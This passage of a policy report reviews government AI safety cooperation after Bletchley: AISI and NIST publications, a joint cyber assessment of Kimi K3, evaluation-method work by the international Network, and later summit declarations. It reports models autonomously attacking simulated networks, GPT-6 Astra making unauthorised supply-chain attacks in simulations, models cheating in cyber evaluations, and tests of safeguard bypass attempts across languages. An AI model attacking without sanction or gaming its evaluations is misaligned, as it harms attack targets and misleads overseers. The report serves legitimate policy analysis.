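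For Britain, the criticism is right about bias. None of the posts on AISI's blog since the change has bias or discrimination as its stated subject. But the criticism is overstated if it means that AISI now studies only hackers and weapons. Since the change, AISI has published work on whether models can copy themselves, whether they would sabotage safety research, how they persuade people and whether chatbots misinform voters. It has also looked at flattery by chatbots and AI's effect on workers' productivity.

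The American record is narrower. The three model assessments NIST has highlighted from 2026 all concern Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST has also issued guidance on the statistics of model evaluation, on monitoring AI after release and on handling incidents during training and testing. That guidance is useful, but the public can learn little from it about the risks of any particular American model. Much of what governments have published about those risks comes from Britain.

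The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, it has not stopped publishing altogether. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much AI adds to what a person can do. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### A worked example: Kimi K3

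In July 2026 AISI and the American centre tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes the results.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built around a real flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn the flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. The last and most serious stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The most capable models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

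The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the best two |
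| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, but it could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network without help, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The American models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so the table compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

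These numbers are less exact than they look. One success in ten attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, which made the test easier than a real attack. The token limit may have lowered the model's success rate, since AISI has found that models can do more with more computing power. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

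The tests also go out of date quickly. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, once a model succeeds every time, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

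There is no sign that the Kimi K3 assessment changed the model's release. Moonshot had made the model available on 16 July, a week before the two institutes published it, and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported no delay or new safeguard and had no authority to require either.

Testing before release does not guarantee that the developer will change anything either. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found that it made unauthorised attacks in simulated exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The decision to release the model was OpenAI's alone, and the company still released it. OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour.

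## How far governments cooperated

Since Bletchley, governments have cooperated most on methods for testing AI, less on testing models together and least on common rules. Nine of the 28 Bletchley countries pass the third test, on cooperation, fairly clearly because they have worked with other governments on shared testing methods and joint tests. For most of the others, the main evidence of cooperation is a signature on a summit statement, which is not enough to pass.

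### Sharing methods

Most of this work happens in the Network, a group of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies founded in November 2024. It had ten members in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They are the EU and nine Bletchley countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are represented only through the EU. The other fourteen Bletchley countries, including China, India and Brazil, are not represented.

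A model's score depends partly on who tests it, and the members are trying to solve this problem. A tester who allows more attempts, writes better prompts or gives the model more software tools will usually get a higher score. If testers in London and Tokyo report different results for the same model, the difference may come entirely from their methods.

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and two months later published a list of points they agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight such points. For example, testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and give estimates of uncertainty. The members left five questions open, including how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model.

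In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, the Network presented its first formal guidance for outside organisations that test AI. It explains how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and record what happened during a test. It also covers capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can. Three members published papers on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except on topics such as weapons datasets and ways around safeguards. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a result could change.

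The guidance is not binding, and the Network took twenty months to produce it. Still, it is the kind of shared work on evaluation that the Declaration called for, and it gives smaller countries methods they would struggle to develop alone.

Some governments also work in pairs. On 12 November 2026, Britain and Norway, which is not a Bletchley country, said they would explore closer cooperation between Britain's AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, including sharing good practice on testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations.

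### Testing models together

The Network has published three joint exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made up facts missing from a text it was given.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had one part on cybersecurity and another on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij et al., 2026) describes the language part, which Singapore led. Participants tested two open-weight models in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to bypass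 the models' safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages also reviewed them.

The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English therefore cannot assume they work as well in Telugu, and a government that relies on an AI judge may miss the weaker safeguards.

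The third exercise, in July 2025, was about agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah et al., 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two other models judged their behaviour. Human annotators then assessed the same behaviour and could consult the AI verdicts. This may have made the human check less independent, since people who can see a verdict tend to agree with it.

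The participants were more interested in flaws in the testing method than in the scores. That was sensible at such an early stage, but the exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether any particular agent is safe.

These exercises count as joint testing, but they required little of companies or governments. Anyone could download the models used in the pilot and the language tests, so no company had to hand over an unreleased product and no government had to share secrets. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Vij and colleagues do not list it as a participant in the language tests. By November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had found no published exercise after the one in July 2025.

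Only Britain and the United States took part in the cyber tests of Kimi K3, which suggests that governments prefer to do their most sensitive testing with a close ally rather than with a group of ten.

### From safety to measurement

The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK AI Security Institute described the Network's work as "re-focused" on the science of evaluation.

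Such a group could improve its measurements for years without ever saying that a model is too dangerous to release. There is some reason to worry about this, because one of the five open questions is basic for a group founded to work on safety. Members and companies had not settled whether testers should use risk models, which explain how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. American officials also describe the Network in terms that have little to do with safety. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

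The members argue that governments need comparable tests before they can agree on a danger threshold, because otherwise a model could cross it in one country's test and stay below it in another's. The language tests support this argument because both the translation and the choice of judge can change a result.

The members are right that measurement should come first. But their argument holds only if something follows the measurements, and the next step the Network has announced is more guidance, this time on agents. The Network may also have changed its name to keep the United States involved, since Washington had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. If so, the change was probably worthwhile, because a network without the country that has most of the leading developers would have less to measure.

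### The Paris and New Delhi summits

Governments have made much less progress on common rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France, but that summit produced none.

France and India co-chaired the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. Britain had a point, because the statement gave more attention to jobs, energy use and wider access to AI than to the dangers that had prompted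 the Bletchley summit.

The text from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew wider support. More than 80 countries endorsed it, this time including the United States, Britain and China. It was easy to sign because it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The text added no common rule or threshold to what governments had agreed in 2023.

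### The September Call and the Paris Declaration

A more demanding text came from a group led by Norway and Finland, neither of which had been at Bletchley. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ten Bletchley countries signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch.

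The leaders asked for three things that go further than the Declaration:

1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

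The third request revives an idea that governments had put off at Bletchley, that a certain level of ability should trigger action. However, the leaders did not name a threshold, and a request to "explore" the institution does not commit anyone to creating it. The first request is addressed to companies, but testing is mandatory only if a government requires it, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws.

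Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies in support of a second text. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is separate from the 2025 summit statement. The Dutch page lists nine states. Five are Bletchley countries (Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands), and the other four are Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has a shorter list, without Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and notes that the text was still open to new endorsements.

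Companies signed the same text as governments, which they had not done with the Bletchley Declaration. The corporate signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose own government had not signed, as well as Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

The Paris Declaration is more specific than the Bletchley text in several places. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. A dangerous model could cause harm before its release, when many rules do not yet apply. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories together agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository, which would put the Network's work on comparable tests to use. They also want faster warnings about serious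 incidents.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. The wording supports this view. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it may continue to do so. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in Britain, where the standards for frontier developers are still voluntary. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the text leaves the rules to each country.

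Even the wording was not quite settled, since the French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities and the version on the Canadian prime minister's site does not.

| Text | United States | China | Britain | Main additions to the 2023 Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused | More on jobs, energy use and access |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | More on spreading the benefits of AI |
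| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch | Mandatory testing, a possible international institution |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Shutdown mechanisms, shared test results, whistleblower channels |

Thirteen of the 28 Bletchley countries appear on at least one of the two lists from autumn 2026. The other fifteen include the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Korea. South Korea already has a binding law that covers frontier models, so its absence from the lists is weak evidence about its policy.

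### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the larger powers back into international cooperation on AI. Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under the proposed Manchester Compact, countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham is particularly worried that AI may soon improve itself without human direction.

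The principle of permanent human control would be clearer than anything in the 2023 text, which treated loss of control as a risk to study and manage. Fifteen Bletchley countries belong to the G20, including the United States, China and India, so the compact could reach governments that backed neither text in the autumn. But the G20 works by consensus, so any one of those governments could weaken it. The compact is still only a proposal, so it does not count as cooperation under the third test.

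### The American and Chinese camps

One obstacle to a global agreement on AI is that governments disagree about whether it is needed. The United States sees no need for global controls on AI, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States one of the two votes against. China's position looks more cooperative, but China risks little by taking it as long as American opposition makes strong UN oversight unlikely.

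China is also building its own forum. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be headquartered in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the organisation's aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The report mentions no plans for testing models or setting thresholds, so it is too early to treat the organisation as a rival to the Network in technical work.

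The two groups could in principle share methods. A standard way to report uncertainty would reveal no secrets, and the United States and China both have an interest in preventing people from using AI to build biological weapons. But China seems very unlikely to join the Network, because the United States wants to use it to counter "authoritarian influence". The Bletchley Declaration was unusual because both governments accepted a text about the dangers of frontier AI. Of the four later texts in the table, both signed only New Delhi's, which required very little of them.

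### Sharing models with allies

American policy also makes cooperation among allies harder. In 2026, US export controls suspended some of Anthropic's models. Such controls are meant to keep powerful technology from adversaries, but they can also block an allied government's testers unless officials exempt them. A government that treats a model as a strategic asset has a reason to limit who examines it, and the most capable models are the ones other governments most need to test.

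The American testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is secret, so it is still unclear whether it bars companies from sharing unreleased models with allied institutes. Because the framework is voluntary, a company might reasonably conclude that it can share its models with anyone.

The White House's brief request to keep new models from AISI is evidence against cooperation, though its withdrawal suggests that there may be no firm ban. The joint work on Kimi K3 does not show whether the US government would cooperate on American models, because Kimi K3 is Chinese and there were no American secrets to protect. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House would probably ask before sending its next model to AISI.
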